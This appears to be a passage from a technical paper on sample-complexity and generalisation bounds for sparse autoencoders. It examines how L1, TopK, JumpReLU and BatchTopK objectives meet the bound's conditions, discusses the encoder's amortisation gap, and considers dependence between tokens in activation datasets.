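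None of these refinements removes the factor $mp$ for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, and there is some evidence that it is necessary. Ma, Magner and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding*, study data in the form of matrices, with one dictionary for the rows and another for the columns. Their upper bound on the deviation again depends on the total number of dictionary entries. They also prove that any method that succeeds for every distribution needs a sample at least proportional to that total, up to logarithmic factors. The proof of this lower bound covers codes of rank one and dictionaries whose number of atoms stays within a constant multiple of the data's dimensions. Both bounds on the sample size scale with the number of entries, but for a target error $\epsilon$ the upper bound grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ and the lower bound only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$.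 Because the lower bound concerns the worst distribution, a sample much smaller than $mp$ could still be enough for activations with more structure than the theorem assumes.

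## Which norm constraints and sparsity penalties satisfy the bound's conditions

The theorem does not cover an SAE if its encoder misses the best code or its objective violates the conditions on the penalty. We assume for now that every activation gets its optimal code. The L1 penalty then meets the conditions, provided the atoms have fixed length. TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK do not penalize the size of a coefficient, which causes most of the difficulties.

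### The L1 penalty and the length of the atoms

A ReLU SAE has no negative coefficients, so its penalty is $\lambda\|z\|_1$ for nonnegative codes and infinite for all others. This penalty is never negative (A1). It is lower semicontinuous (A2) because $\lambda\|z\|_1$ is continuous and limits of nonnegative codes are nonnegative. It grows in proportion to the code (A3) and is zero at the zero code (A4). Ruling out negative entries does not change $\bar g(t) = t/\lambda$, so the Lipschitz constant for activations in the unit ball is still $1/(2\lambda)$. SAE objectives usually omit the factor $\frac12$ on the squared error, so an SAE's $\lambda$ corresponds to $\lambda/2$ in the theorem.

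The bound needs a small extension to include the decoder's offset. If the offset has norm at most 1, moving it by $\Delta$ changes the loss by at most $2\Delta$, and the cover needs $m$ more coordinates. This raises the exponent $h$ from $mp$ to $m(p+1)$, a negligible increase, but the loss can now be as large as 2 instead of $\frac12$.

None of these checks involves the length of the atoms, and Gribonval and colleagues say in a footnote that they constrain the dictionary only to keep the covering number finite. The L1 objective still needs the constraint, because lengthening the atoms and shrinking the codes to match lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. For example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the activation $e_1$ and the single atom $a e_1$, the optimal loss is 0.095 for $a = 1$, about 0.01 for $a = 10$ and about 0.001 for $a = 100$.

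With enough atoms, the same thing happens for every activation at once. Any point is a non-negative combination of the $m$ coordinate directions and the vector with all entries $-1$. Lengthening these $m+1$ atoms therefore drives the loss to zero on any bounded distribution, even if the codes are not sparse. No dictionary reaches zero loss, and a low loss is not evidence of sparse structure.

The first of the two usual repairs sets the length of each atom to 1, as in the training recipe that Nelson and colleagues adopt from Gao and colleagues. Requiring a length of at most 1 would work equally well, because lengthening an atom never raises the optimal L1 loss.

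The second repair leaves the atoms free and weights each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom $d_j$, so that the penalty is $\lambda\sum_j \|d_j\|_2\, z_j$. This depends on the dictionary as well as the code, so the theorem does not apply as stated. But we can rescale. Write $u_j = d_j/\|d_j\|_2$ and $\tilde z_j = \|d_j\|_2\, z_j$. Then

$$\sum_j z_j d_j = \sum_j \tilde z_j u_j, \qquad \lambda\sum_j \|d_j\|_2\, z_j = \lambda\|\tilde z\|_1 .$$

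The loss equals that of the unit-norm dictionary with atoms $u_j$ under the ordinary L1 penalty, and the bound also holds with the same constants.

### TopK and nearly dependent atoms

Rescaling the atoms does not affect TopK, whose penalty depends only on the number of nonzero coefficients, so the unit-norm constraint is just a convention here. TopK's hard limit on that number violates A3, so the proof uses B1 to B3 instead and requires the lower restricted isometry condition.

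Suppose a dictionary contains two unit atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.95. The code with entries $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ on these atoms has length 1, but

$$\|Dz\|_2^2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - 0.95 = 0.05,$$

so $1-\delta$ can be at most 0.05. This one pair has limited effect on the bound, which depends on $\delta$ only through a logarithm. For $k = 32$, $\beta$ is 5.3 times $mp$ when $\delta = 0$ and 6.8 times $mp$ when $\delta = 0.95$. Even if the cosine is 0.9999, which puts the atoms less than a degree apart, the factor is only 9.9. Only exact dependence, with $\delta = 1$, makes the bound infinite.

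Trained SAEs may come close to that. Shi and colleagues report that the developers of Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, expect many of its latents to overlap. They also describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which 593 latents of an ordinary SAE clustered around a single high-variance direction.

Keeping the cosines between atoms moderate does not guarantee $\delta < 1$ either. A sparsity limit favours merged atoms, so a dictionary might contain orthogonal atoms $a$ and $b$ for two properties and a third atom $c = (a+b)/\sqrt2$ for their conjunction. Their pairwise cosines are at most 0.71, but $a + b - \sqrt2\,c = 0$, so this dictionary has $\delta = 1$ for $k \ge 3$.

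Requiring well-separated atoms may be a mistake. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) considers concepts arranged in a hierarchy, where directions on different levels are orthogonal but directions on the same level may overlap. If a language model stores its features this way, a strict enough separation condition excludes the true dictionary.

One might hope that atoms in 768 dimensions are nearly orthogonal by default. Vainsencher and colleagues bound the probability that the Babel function of a random dictionary exceeds $\frac12$ by

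$$\frac{1}{e^{(m-2)/(10k\log p)^2} - 1}.$$

For $m = 768$, $p = 24{,}576$ and $k = 32$, this bound on the probability is about 13,700, and it drops below 1 only when $m$ exceeds seven million. The theorem also requires the dictionary's Babel function to be below 1, but by a rough calculation it is about 4 for a random dictionary of this size. The lower restricted isometry condition is weaker, but it covers about $10^{105}$ sets of 32 atoms, which is too many to check.

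### Non-negative codes

Both troublesome combinations above use coefficients of mixed sign. Nelson and colleagues point out that TopK SAEs normally allow only positive coefficients, and that B2 has to hold only for codes the SAE allows. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.95 then cause no problem, because the cross term in $\|Dz\|_2^2$ is positive and so $\|Dz\|_2 \ge \|z\|_2$. Gribonval and colleagues use the same observation for non-negative matrix factorisation, where non-negative inner products between atoms are enough.

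Now the problem is atoms that point in nearly opposite directions. If their cosine is $-0.95$, two equal positive coefficients nearly cancel and again give 0.05. Such pairs are common in trained dictionaries, according to work by Zhu, Khalili and Zhu that Nelson and colleagues cite, since an SAE without negative coefficients needs two atoms to represent both signs of one direction. The three directions at 120 degrees in the earlier example cancel completely, so B2 fails for $k \ge 3$ even though no pair is close to opposite.

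### Whether the condition is necessary

Without some such condition, as Vainsencher and colleagues proved, no single Lipschitz constant works for all unit-norm dictionaries. So this proof needs one. The uniform deviation itself does not. With signed $k$-sparse codes, the loss depends on the dictionary only through the subspaces that sets of $k$ atoms span:

$$f_x(D) = \min_{|S| = k}\; \tfrac12\big(\|x\|_2^2 - x^\top P_S\, x\big),$$

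where $P_S$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the atoms in $S$. If we replace every $P_S$ by a projection within $\epsilon$ of it in operator norm, the loss of an activation in the unit ball changes by at most $\epsilon/2$, however nearly dependent the atoms are. The orthogonal projections form a closed and bounded set, so finitely many collections of them cover every possible dictionary. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound then work as before, and the uniform deviation goes to zero with no condition on the dictionary at all.

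This cover is absurdly large, because it treats all $10^{105}$ subspaces as if they were unrelated. One can do much better by noting that, for a given activation, whether the loss exceeds a threshold depends on the signs of polynomials in the $mp$ entries of $D$. Standard bounds on the number of possible sign patterns lead to a deviation of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{mp \cdot k\log(ep/k)}{n}} .$$

For the sizes above, $k\log(ep/k)$ is about 245. With a billion activations and $\delta = 0.95$, the corresponding logarithm in the sharper form of the theorem is about 15. Dropping the condition thus costs roughly a factor of four in the deviation, leaving constants aside. The lower restricted isometry makes the proof easy and the constants good, but generalisation doesn't hinge on it. (It matters more for whether the codes are unique, which is a separate question.)

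### Isometry on the codes that occur

Nelson and colleagues relax the condition to one they can measure. Their approximate restricted isometry requires $\|Dz\|_2^2$ to lie between $(1-\delta)\|z\|_2^2$ and $(1+\delta)\|z\|_2^2$, but only for codes $z$ supported on the union of the active latents of two activations.

As a further shortcut, they take one activation and pick the $2k$ latents whose values before sparsification are largest in magnitude, to stand in for a difficult pair of codes. They then compute the eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of the matrix of inner products between the corresponding atoms, and average $(\mu_i - 1)^2$. For unit-norm atoms, this average equals the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the other $2k-1$ atoms, averaged over all $2k$ atoms, so it is zero only if the atoms are all orthogonal.

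The reported values below are for SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$, fitted to 768-dimensional activations from the small open language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. AbsTopK selects coefficients by absolute value, so they can be negative. The iSAE is an AbsTopK SAE trained with the measured quantity as an extra penalty.

| Activations | TopK | AbsTopK | iSAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
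| Pythia-160M | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.114 |
| DINOv2 | 0.163 | 0.159 | 0.130 |
| Synthetic, random true features | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.101 |

Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about $79/768 \approx 0.103$, which is close to the values on synthetic data. The TopK atoms on Pythia overlap somewhat more, with a root-mean-square cosine of 0.048, against 0.036 for random directions. The extra penalty removes most of this excess and barely changes the reconstruction error, which rises from 0.177 to 0.179 on Pythia.

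An average like this cannot bound $\delta$ from above, because $\delta$ depends on the worst eigenvalue. If two of the 80 atoms were identical, the matrix would be singular and $\delta$ would be at least 1, but the pair would add only $2/80 = 0.025$ to the score. The score does give a lower bound, since it implies that $\delta$ is at least $\sqrt{0.183} \approx 0.43$ on some of the sets measured for Pythia. The sets also come from the SAE's own encoder, and optimal codes might use different combinations of atoms. The measurements do support the claim that the atoms active on a typical token are fairly well separated, far better than a worst-case search over the dictionary would indicate.

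### JumpReLU and a cap on the coefficients

The penalty of a JumpReLU SAE, $\lambda\|z\|_0$, passes three of the four checks. It is never negative, is zero at the zero code, and is lower semicontinuous, because the number of nonzero entries can drop in a limit but cannot jump up. Like the hard limit, it fails A3, because the penalty does not depend on the size of the nonzero entries. It also fails B1, because it takes values other than zero and infinity.

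Gribonval and colleagues exclude the penalty $\sum_j \arctan^2(z_j)$, a smooth imitation of the L0 count, because it too levels off. Their framework does admit some nonconvex penalties, such as the quasi-norms $\|z\|_q = (\sum_j |z_j|^q)^{1/q}$ with $0 < q < 1$, which favour sparse codes more strongly than L1 does. These quasi-norms have the same Lipschitz constant as L1 because $\|z\|_q \ge \|z\|_1$.

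A cap on the coefficients repairs the L0 penalty. Allow only codes whose entries lie between 0 and some number $M$, and set the penalty to infinity elsewhere. The penalty is now coercive, and A1, A2 and A4 still hold because the allowed set is closed and contains zero. For an activation in the unit ball, the zero code has a loss of at most $\frac12$, so the best code has at most $1/(2\lambda)$ nonzero entries. Hence

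$$\|z\|_1 \le \frac{M}{2\lambda},$$

and this is also the Lipschitz constant. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $M = 10$ it is 500, and $\beta$ is 9.0 times $mp$. The L1 penalty with the same $\lambda$ has a factor of 6.7.

The same cap works for TopK. Codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries, none above $M$, satisfy $\|z\|_1 \le kM$, so the penalty meets A1 to A4 and the lower restricted isometry becomes unnecessary. For $k = 32$ and $M = 10$, the factor is 8.6. This seems the better way to apply the theorem to a real SAE, because checking $M$, unlike checking $\delta$, only requires finding the largest coefficient. The cap can also be chosen after seeing the data, if the theorem is applied to $M = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on with the permitted failure probability halved each time. This increases $u$ by 0.7 per step.

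The cap does change the loss of dictionaries that reconstruct by letting huge coefficients cancel. In the earlier example of two atoms about $\epsilon$ apart, the coefficients had to be about $1/\epsilon$, so a cap of 10 rules them out once $\epsilon$ is below about 0.1. That example needs a negative coefficient, so for signed codes the cap applies to absolute values. The cap also assumes atoms of fixed length, since otherwise a longer atom could compensate for a smaller coefficient.

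### BatchTopK

BatchTopK raises a different problem. An activation's error can depend on the other activations in its batch, because they all share one budget of $Bk$ nonzero entries. For example, with orthonormal atoms, $k = 1$ and batches of two, reconstructing the activation $0.8e_1 + 0.6e_2$ exactly requires two latents. If the other activation is $e_3$, the two largest coefficients are 1 and 0.8, so the $0.6e_2$ component is dropped and the first activation's error is $\frac12 \cdot 0.36 = 0.18$. If the other activation is $0.1e_3$, both components of the first are kept and its error is zero.

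There is thus no function $f_x(D)$ whose expectation could serve as the population risk. The natural substitute is the expected loss of a random batch of size $B$, and for this the proof survives almost intact. Suppose we exchange one activation in the sample for another. Giving the newcomer the zero code and leaving all other codes alone keeps the batch within its budget, so the total loss changes by at most $\frac12$ and the average over $n$ activations by at most $1/(2n)$. The bounded-differences inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to functions of this kind, then gives

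$$\Pr(\text{deviation} > \gamma) \le 2e^{-8n\gamma^2},$$

the same as for separate activations. With a cap $M$, the codes in one batch have a combined L1 norm of at most $BkM$, so the Lipschitz constant per activation is again $kM$. The uniform deviation bound keeps its numerical form, provided that the activations are independent and the assignment to batches does not depend on their values.

But a user of the SAE wants to know the loss on one new activation, not on a batch. BatchTopK restores a per-activation loss by using a fixed threshold after training, so each activation's code no longer depends on the others. This threshold corresponds to an L0 penalty. With orthonormal atoms, the optimal code under $\lambda\|z\|_0$ keeps exactly the coefficients above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. The check for JumpReLU, including the cap, therefore applies here too.

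The loss with the threshold on the training activations still predicts the loss on new ones. However, the threshold does not restore the comparison with the best possible dictionary, because BatchTopK training minimises the batch loss rather than the loss with the threshold, and the difference between the two is included in the optimisation gap $\rho$.

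## From the best code to the encoder's code

So far, every activation has had its optimal code. An SAE instead uses whatever code its encoder computes in one pass. To compare the two losses on one scale, we give the SAE's squared error the factor $\frac12$ from $f_x$ and leave out the decoder's offset. For a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty,

$$\ell_\theta(x) = \tfrac12\|x - Dz_\theta(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z_\theta(x)\|_1, \qquad z_\theta(x) = \max(0,\, Wx + b).$$

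The encoder's code is one of the candidates in the infimum that defines $f_x(D)$, so $f_x(D) \le \ell_\theta(x)$ for every activation $x$. An upper bound on $f_x(D)$ therefore does not imply an upper bound on $\ell_\theta(x)$.

If the dictionary has a single atom $e_1$, the activation is $e_1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, then the optimal coefficient is 0.9, with a loss of 0.095. An encoder with the row $0.9e_1$ outputs this coefficient. With the same dictionary, the loss is 0.5 for an encoder with a zero row and 41.5 for one with the row $10e_1$, even though the atom matches the activation exactly.

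The amortisation gap is the average of this extra loss, $G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\ell_\theta(x) - f_x(D)]$. Write $G_n$ for the average gap on the training sample, and $R_n$ and $R$ for the empirical and population risks of the SAE. Then

$$R(\theta) - R_n(\theta) = \big[F(D) - F_n(D)\big] + \big[G(\theta) - G_n(\theta)\big].$$

The classical theorem controls only the first bracketed term. The second can be large if the encoder works better on the training activations than on new ones.

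### A deviation bound for the ReLU SAE

The same covering argument can handle both bracketed terms at once if the cover includes the encoder. The following derivation is our own adaptation, not a published theorem.

Suppose that activations lie in the unit ball, atoms are no longer than 1, and each encoder row $w_j$ with its bias $b_j$ satisfies $\|w_j\|_2 + |b_j| \le \omega$ for some $\omega \ge 1$. No coefficient can then exceed $\omega$, so $\|z_\theta(x)\|_1 \le p\omega$ and the residual is no longer than $1 + p\omega$. The largest possible loss is

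$$B = \tfrac12(1 + p\omega)^2 + \lambda p\omega.$$

Now move every atom by at most $\epsilon$, and every encoder row and its bias by at most $\epsilon$ in total. Since ReLU never enlarges a difference, each coefficient changes by at most $\epsilon$, and $\|z\|_1$ changes by at most $p\epsilon$. The reconstruction changes for two reasons. The atoms have moved, which contributes at most $p\omega\epsilon$, and the coefficients have changed, which contributes at most $p\epsilon$. Multiplying the sum by the largest residual and adding the change in the penalty gives the Lipschitz constant

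$$L = p\,\big[(1+\omega)(1+p\omega) + \lambda\big].$$

An SAE of this kind has $p(2m+1)$ parameters, about twice as many as the dictionary alone, and $(3\omega/\epsilon)^{p(2m+1)}$ balls of radius $\epsilon$ cover the admissible set. The constant $L$ is enormous but never exceeds $4B$, so $\epsilon = 1/(4\sqrt n)$ is fine enough. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound then give, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-u}$,

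$$\sup_\theta |R_n(\theta) - R(\theta)| \;\le\; B\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{p(2m+1)\log(12\,\omega\sqrt n) + u}{2n}}\right).$$

Apart from the factor $B$, the encoder costs little. It doubles the number of parameters and changes the logarithm.

### Overshooting

The factor $B$ makes the bound too loose to be useful. An optimal code's loss is at most $\frac12\|x\|_2^2$, the loss of the zero code, but an encoder's code can do worse. For 24,576 latents and $\omega = 1$, $B$ is about 300 million, compared with $\frac12$ for the optimal code.

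A better proof could not avoid this. Suppose one activation occurs once in a billion tokens, and an SAE's encoder rows all point along it while its atoms all point the opposite way. On that activation every latent fires and the loss is $B$. A sample of a billion activations misses it with a probability of about 37%. The training loss then omits the 0.3 that this activation adds to the population risk. For comparison, the zero code's entire risk is at most 0.5.

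Clipping the loss removes the problem. Define

$$\bar\ell_\theta(x) = \min\big\{\ell_\theta(x),\; \tfrac12\|x\|_2^2\big\}.$$

This is the loss of a slightly modified SAE, which compares its reconstruction with the activation and outputs the zero code whenever the encoder's code does worse. Clipping cannot increase the Lipschitz constant, and the loss now lies between 0 and $\frac12$. With $\epsilon = 1/(L\sqrt n)$, the uniform deviation of the clipped loss is at most

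$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{p(2m+1)\log(3\,\omega L\sqrt n) + u}{8n}} .$$

This bound has the same form as the sharper version of the classical bound, and the huge $L$ appears only inside the logarithm. With 24,576 latents, 768 dimensions, $\omega = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and a billion activations, $L$ is about 1.2 billion and the logarithm is 32, compared with 13 for optimal codes. The larger logarithm and the doubled parameter count make the bound 2.2 times as large as the classical one.

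Clipping never raises the training loss, so the expected clipped loss of a trained SAE is at most its ordinary training loss plus this deviation. How often and how badly the unmodified SAE overshoots on new activations still has to be measured.

The bound from the covering argument depends on the total number of weights, even though only a few latents are active at a time. *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) studies how much sparsity can improve such bounds for ReLU networks with a single output and one hidden layer of $p$ units, where at most $k$ units are active on any input from a fixed set. The paper bounds the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs and which controls the uniform deviation. For fixed bounds on the weights, this complexity is of order $\sqrt{pk/n}$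 up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on $m$. A matching lower bound shows that $p$ cannot be replaced by $k$ in general, because different inputs can activate different units.

One coordinate of a ReLU SAE's reconstruction is a network of this type. The full reconstruction has $m$ such outputs, which share their hidden units, and the theorem does not cover their joint squared error. A side result in the same paper does apply directly to the SAE. It shows that a network without biases that is $k$-sparse on the entire ball has at most $2k$ nonzero units, because for almost every $x$, each nonzero unit is active at either $x$ or $-x$. A wide ReLU SAE is therefore sparse only because of its biases or because the activations avoid much of the ball.

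### TopK and sudden swaps

The Lipschitz step fails for TopK because an arbitrarily small change in the encoder's weights can make the loss jump. Suppose the atoms are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the activation is $e_1$, $k = 1$, and the encoder rows are $e_1$ and $0.999e_1$. TopK selects the first latent, which reconstructs the activation exactly. If the second row changes by 0.002 to $1.001e_1$, TopK selects the second latent instead, the reconstruction becomes $1.001e_2$, and the loss jumps from 0 to about 1. Switching between optimal codes causes no such jump because codes that tie for the best have the same loss, whereas latents that tie in the encoder can lead to very different losses. JumpReLU has the same problem when an entry crosses its threshold.

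For a fixed activation $x$, the signs of about $p^2/2$ differences between entries of $Wx + b$ determine which $k$ latents are active. Each difference is linear in the encoder's weights. While the active set stays the same, the squared error is a polynomial of degree 4 in the weights. The loss is therefore piecewise polynomial. It can jump between pieces, but there are not very many of them, so the argument can count them instead of relying on continuity.

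The pseudo-dimension turns this into a bound. It is the largest number $N$ of activations, each with its own threshold, for which some choice of weights realises every one of the $2^N$ patterns of losses above and below the thresholds. A standard theorem limits the number of sign patterns that $M$ polynomials of degree $d$ in $q$ variables can produce to about $(C\,dM/q)^q$, for a constant $C$. Here $q$ is about $2mp$. The comparisons contribute $Np^2/2$ linear polynomials, and each resulting piece contributes $N$ polynomials of degree 4. The number of patterns can reach $2^N$ only if $N$ is at most a constant times $mp\log p$, so the pseudo-dimension is of this order. For a clipped loss, the uniform deviation is then of order

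$$\sqrt{\frac{mp\log p}{n}} .$$

This application to SAEs is again our own. It needs no bound on the encoder's weights and no condition on the dictionary. It also covers JumpReLU, which compares each latent only with its own threshold, and BatchTopK once a fixed threshold replaces selection across the batch.

This bound improves on the one for optimal TopK codes without the lower restricted isometry by replacing the factor $k\log(ep/k)$ with $\log p$. For 24,576 latents and $k = 32$, the factor falls from about 245 to about 10. An optimal code can use any of the $\binom{p}{k}$ active sets, while an encoder selects one through simple comparisons. The encoder's loss is larger, but its sample average may be a more reliable estimate of its expected value.

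### When the codes themselves matter

A stable loss does not guarantee stable codes. Suppose two atoms both equal $e_1$, the activation is $e_1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Putting the coefficient 0.9 on either atom is optimal. If it is on the first atom and we tilt that atom slightly, the whole coefficient has to move to the second. The loss barely changes, but the first latent drops from 0.9 to 0.

Mehta and Gray (2012) had to deal with this in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* because their loss depends on the codes. In predictive sparse coding, a linear predictor maps each input's optimal L1 code to a label, and training adjusts both the predictor and the dictionary. Attaching a linear classifier to SAE latents is similar, except that SAEs are usually trained without labels and their codes come from an encoder.

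Their solution is a margin. At an optimal L1 code, every active atom has an inner product of exactly $\lambda$, in absolute value, with the residual $x - Dz$, and every inactive atom has one of at most $\lambda$. If at least $p - k$ atoms stay below $\lambda - \tau$, a small change of the dictionary cannot activate any of them. Suppose also that the dictionary satisfies the lower restricted isometry both before and after the change, and write $\mu = 1 - \delta$. Mehta and Gray then prove that a change of size $\epsilon \le \tau^2\lambda/43$, measured in operator norm, moves the code by at most

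$$\frac{3\epsilon\sqrt k}{\lambda\mu} .$$

The permitted change is tiny, about $2\times10^{-7}$ for $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.01$. They conjecture that it should shrink in proportion to $\tau$ instead of $\tau^2$.

To obtain a learning bound, they measure the margin on the training sample and show that it mostly carries over to a second, imaginary sample of the same size. With high probability, all but about $mp\log(3096/(\tau^2\lambda))$ points in the second sample keep at least a third of the margin, where $\tau$ is now the smallest margin in training. The others may have unstable codes, but each can contribute at most the maximum loss. The resulting deviation is of order $\sqrt{mp\log n/n}$, the usual rate, plus terms of order $1/n$ that contain $\tau$ and $\mu$. The bound holds for $n > 387/(\tau^2\lambda)$, or 39 million points in the example.

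Because $\tau$ is a minimum over all training points, a single input with an atom on the verge of activation makes it zero. Mehta and Gray therefore let $k$ exceed the largest number of active atoms observed, so that they can ignore the few atoms closest to activation. In experiments on two collections of handwritten digits, with 50 to 400 atoms, a small increase in $k$ made the margin clearly positive. Those dictionaries are far smaller than an SAE's, so the same small increase may not be enough for billions of tokens and tens of thousands of latents.

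### A single layer cannot always find the code

The deviation bounds do not limit the amortisation gap itself, because a large gap can be the same size on training and new activations. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a one-layer encoder cannot eliminate the gap in general, even when the dictionary is correct and compressed sensing guarantees that the codes are recoverable.

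Their argument is about rank. The following short version uses non-negative codes and includes biases. Let the activations be $x = Ds$ with $p > m$ atoms, where $s$ can be any non-negative code with at most $k \ge 2$ nonzero entries, and let $M = WD$. If features $i$ and $j$ are active at strengths $s_i$ and $s_j$, the encoder's coefficient for feature $i$ is

$$M_{ii}s_i + M_{ij}s_j + b_i ,$$

because ReLU leaves positive entries as they are. Perfect recovery requires this to equal $s_i$ for all positive $s_i$ and $s_j$, so $M_{ii} = 1$, $M_{ij} = 0$ and $b_i = 0$. Applying this to every pair makes $M$ the $p \times p$ identity matrix, which has rank $p$. But $M$ passes through $m$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $m$. TopK and JumpReLU also leave the surviving entries unchanged, and the same argument rules them out.

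The theorem about codes also has a consequence for the loss. If any $2k$ atoms are linearly independent, the true code is the only $k$-sparse code with zero reconstruction error, so under a hard limit of $k$ entries any other code has nonzero error. An encoder makes this kind of error when it overestimates a feature because its neighbour is also active, as in the earlier pentagon example. A more elaborate method can subtract the neighbour's contribution, but one linear map followed by a simple threshold cannot do so for every combination of active features.

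The proof does not show how large the gap is. O'Neill and colleagues stress that it requires the encoder to recover every sparse code exactly. They also discuss earlier theorems on one-layer autoencoders that allow small errors or failures on unlikely codes. Some of these theorems guarantee success when the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. The impossibility result does not apply to encoders with several layers or to iterative algorithms.

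Their experiments give some idea of the size of this gap. They generated activations from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time, and scored codes by their mean absolute correlation with the true codes after one-to-one matching. With the true dictionary fixed, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder, and optimising each code separately scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which optimises every code during training, scored more than 10% higher than the SAE on codes and about 10% higher on the dictionary.

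O'Neill and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders with 16,896 latents on 406 million tokens of GPT-2 small activations. Replacing the one-layer encoder with one that has a hidden layer lowered the normalised squared error from 0.061 to 0.055 and the average number of active latents from 36 to 31. Each encoder was trained with its own dictionary, so part of the improvement may come from a better dictionary. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU.

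### The encoder or the dictionary

Replacing an SAE's encoder while keeping its dictionary can show which of the two is at fault. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 features. In the main comparison, ten features were active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1, and each method trained on 5,000 activations. The training data never paired the first feature with features from the second half of the list, and a separate test set used exactly these combinations.

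They trained several types of SAE, including ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. For each, they froze the dictionary and computed new codes with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that solves the L1 problem for one activation at a time. They compared these codes with those from DL-FISTA, which alternates between FISTA codes and dictionary updates, and from FISTA on the true dictionary. They again scored the codes by their correlation with the true codes.

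| Dictionary | Codes | Typical correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| learned by the SAE | FISTA | about the same |
| learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| true | FISTA | 0.95 or more |

Better inference on the SAE's own dictionary hardly helps, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main problem. Starting FISTA from the encoder's code instead of from zero makes no difference after 100 iterations, as expected for a convex problem. The penalty weight matters somewhat. With 5,000 features and the best penalty weight, FISTA on the SAE's dictionary reached a correlation of 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the encoder and 0.95 for FISTA on the true dictionary. FISTA minimises the same loss we use to measure the amortisation gap, so closing that gap does little for feature recovery when the dictionary's atoms point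 in the wrong directions.

TopK with 100 features is an exception. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with this dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87 even on new combinations. But the TopK encoder's codes reached only about 0.35 to 0.45 in a separate experiment with 100 features, and about half of the latents it activated were wrong. Here the encoder seems to have been weaker than the dictionary.

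The main conclusion is less clear with 10,000 features, where DL-FISTA itself falls to about 0.3. But each feature appears only five times on average in 5,000 activations with ten active features each, so a shortage of data may explain much of the failure at that size. With 100 features, a shortage of data does not explain the poor results of the ReLU and TopK SAEs, because they stayed below about 0.45 even with 100,000 activations, while DL-FISTA rose from about 0.5 with 100 activations to 0.98 with 1,000. Explaining why joint training of the encoder and dictionary produces poor atoms is a problem in non-convex optimisation.

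A larger encoder can still fail on combinations of features that were missing from its training data. In a small example with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units. The encoder then recovered the codes almost perfectly for the combinations in its training data, but it assigned activations from the missing combination to those combinations. A deviation bound does not cover this error because it applies only to new draws from the training distribution. Once the dictionary is fixed, FISTA does not depend on the training distribution.

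The true codes are unknown for real activations, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues evaluated the estimated codes by training classifiers on them. On eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma 2 2B, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on DL-FISTA codes, 94.6% on TopK codes, and 95.6% on the raw activations. DL-FISTA differs from the TopK SAE in both its dictionary and its codes, so these scores don't show how much each contributes to the difference in accuracy.

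## Dependent tokens, rare features and the size of the bound on real activation datasets

The bounds for optimal codes and for encoders both assume that the $n$ training activations are independent draws and require some control over how long an activation can be. Real activation datasets fit neither assumption well. Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem's bound is larger than the loss itself at the usual dataset sizes.

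### Tokens from the same text

A language model computes each activation from all the tokens so far, so activations from one text share most of their context. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured this overlap in two pretrained models by projecting each activation onto the subspace spanned by the activations before it. A window of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance, whereas 500 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would capture only 22%. The correlations also changed with position in the text. This change is harmless if the population risk is defined as the expected loss at a random position in a random text, but the correlations themselves are still a problem.

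Individual latents show the same persistence. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how strongly later activations point along a latent's decoder direction after the latent fires. The signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences pieced together from sentences of different documents, so part of it comes from the document as a whole.

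To see what dependence can cost, suppose every draw is a copy of the first. Then $n$ activations contain as much information as one. (This example also contradicts Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, who argues that standard uniform bounds hold unchanged for arbitrarily dependent data.)

For text, a simple repair is to count documents. Let the dataset consist of $N$ independent texts with $T$ tokens each, so that $n = NT$. The average loss within one text lies between 0 and $\frac12$ when activations lie in the unit ball, and the averages of different texts are independent. Hoeffding's inequality for these $N$ averages gives

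$$\Pr\big(|F_n(D) - F(D)| > \gamma\big) \le 2e^{-8(n/T)\gamma^2},$$

which is the earlier inequality with $n/T$ in place of $n$. The covering argument goes through as before. A general inequality by Janson, which *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022) reviews, leads to the same count. It links every pair of dependent variables in a graph and divides $n$ by the graph's fractional chromatic number, which is $T$ here.

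Ghosh and colleagues used 500 million tokens for their reference SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, in about 490,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens each. Counting contexts instead of tokens as the independent samples increases the error margin for one fixed dictionary by a factor of $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. The uniform bound grows by slightly less, because its logarithmic term is smaller for a smaller sample.

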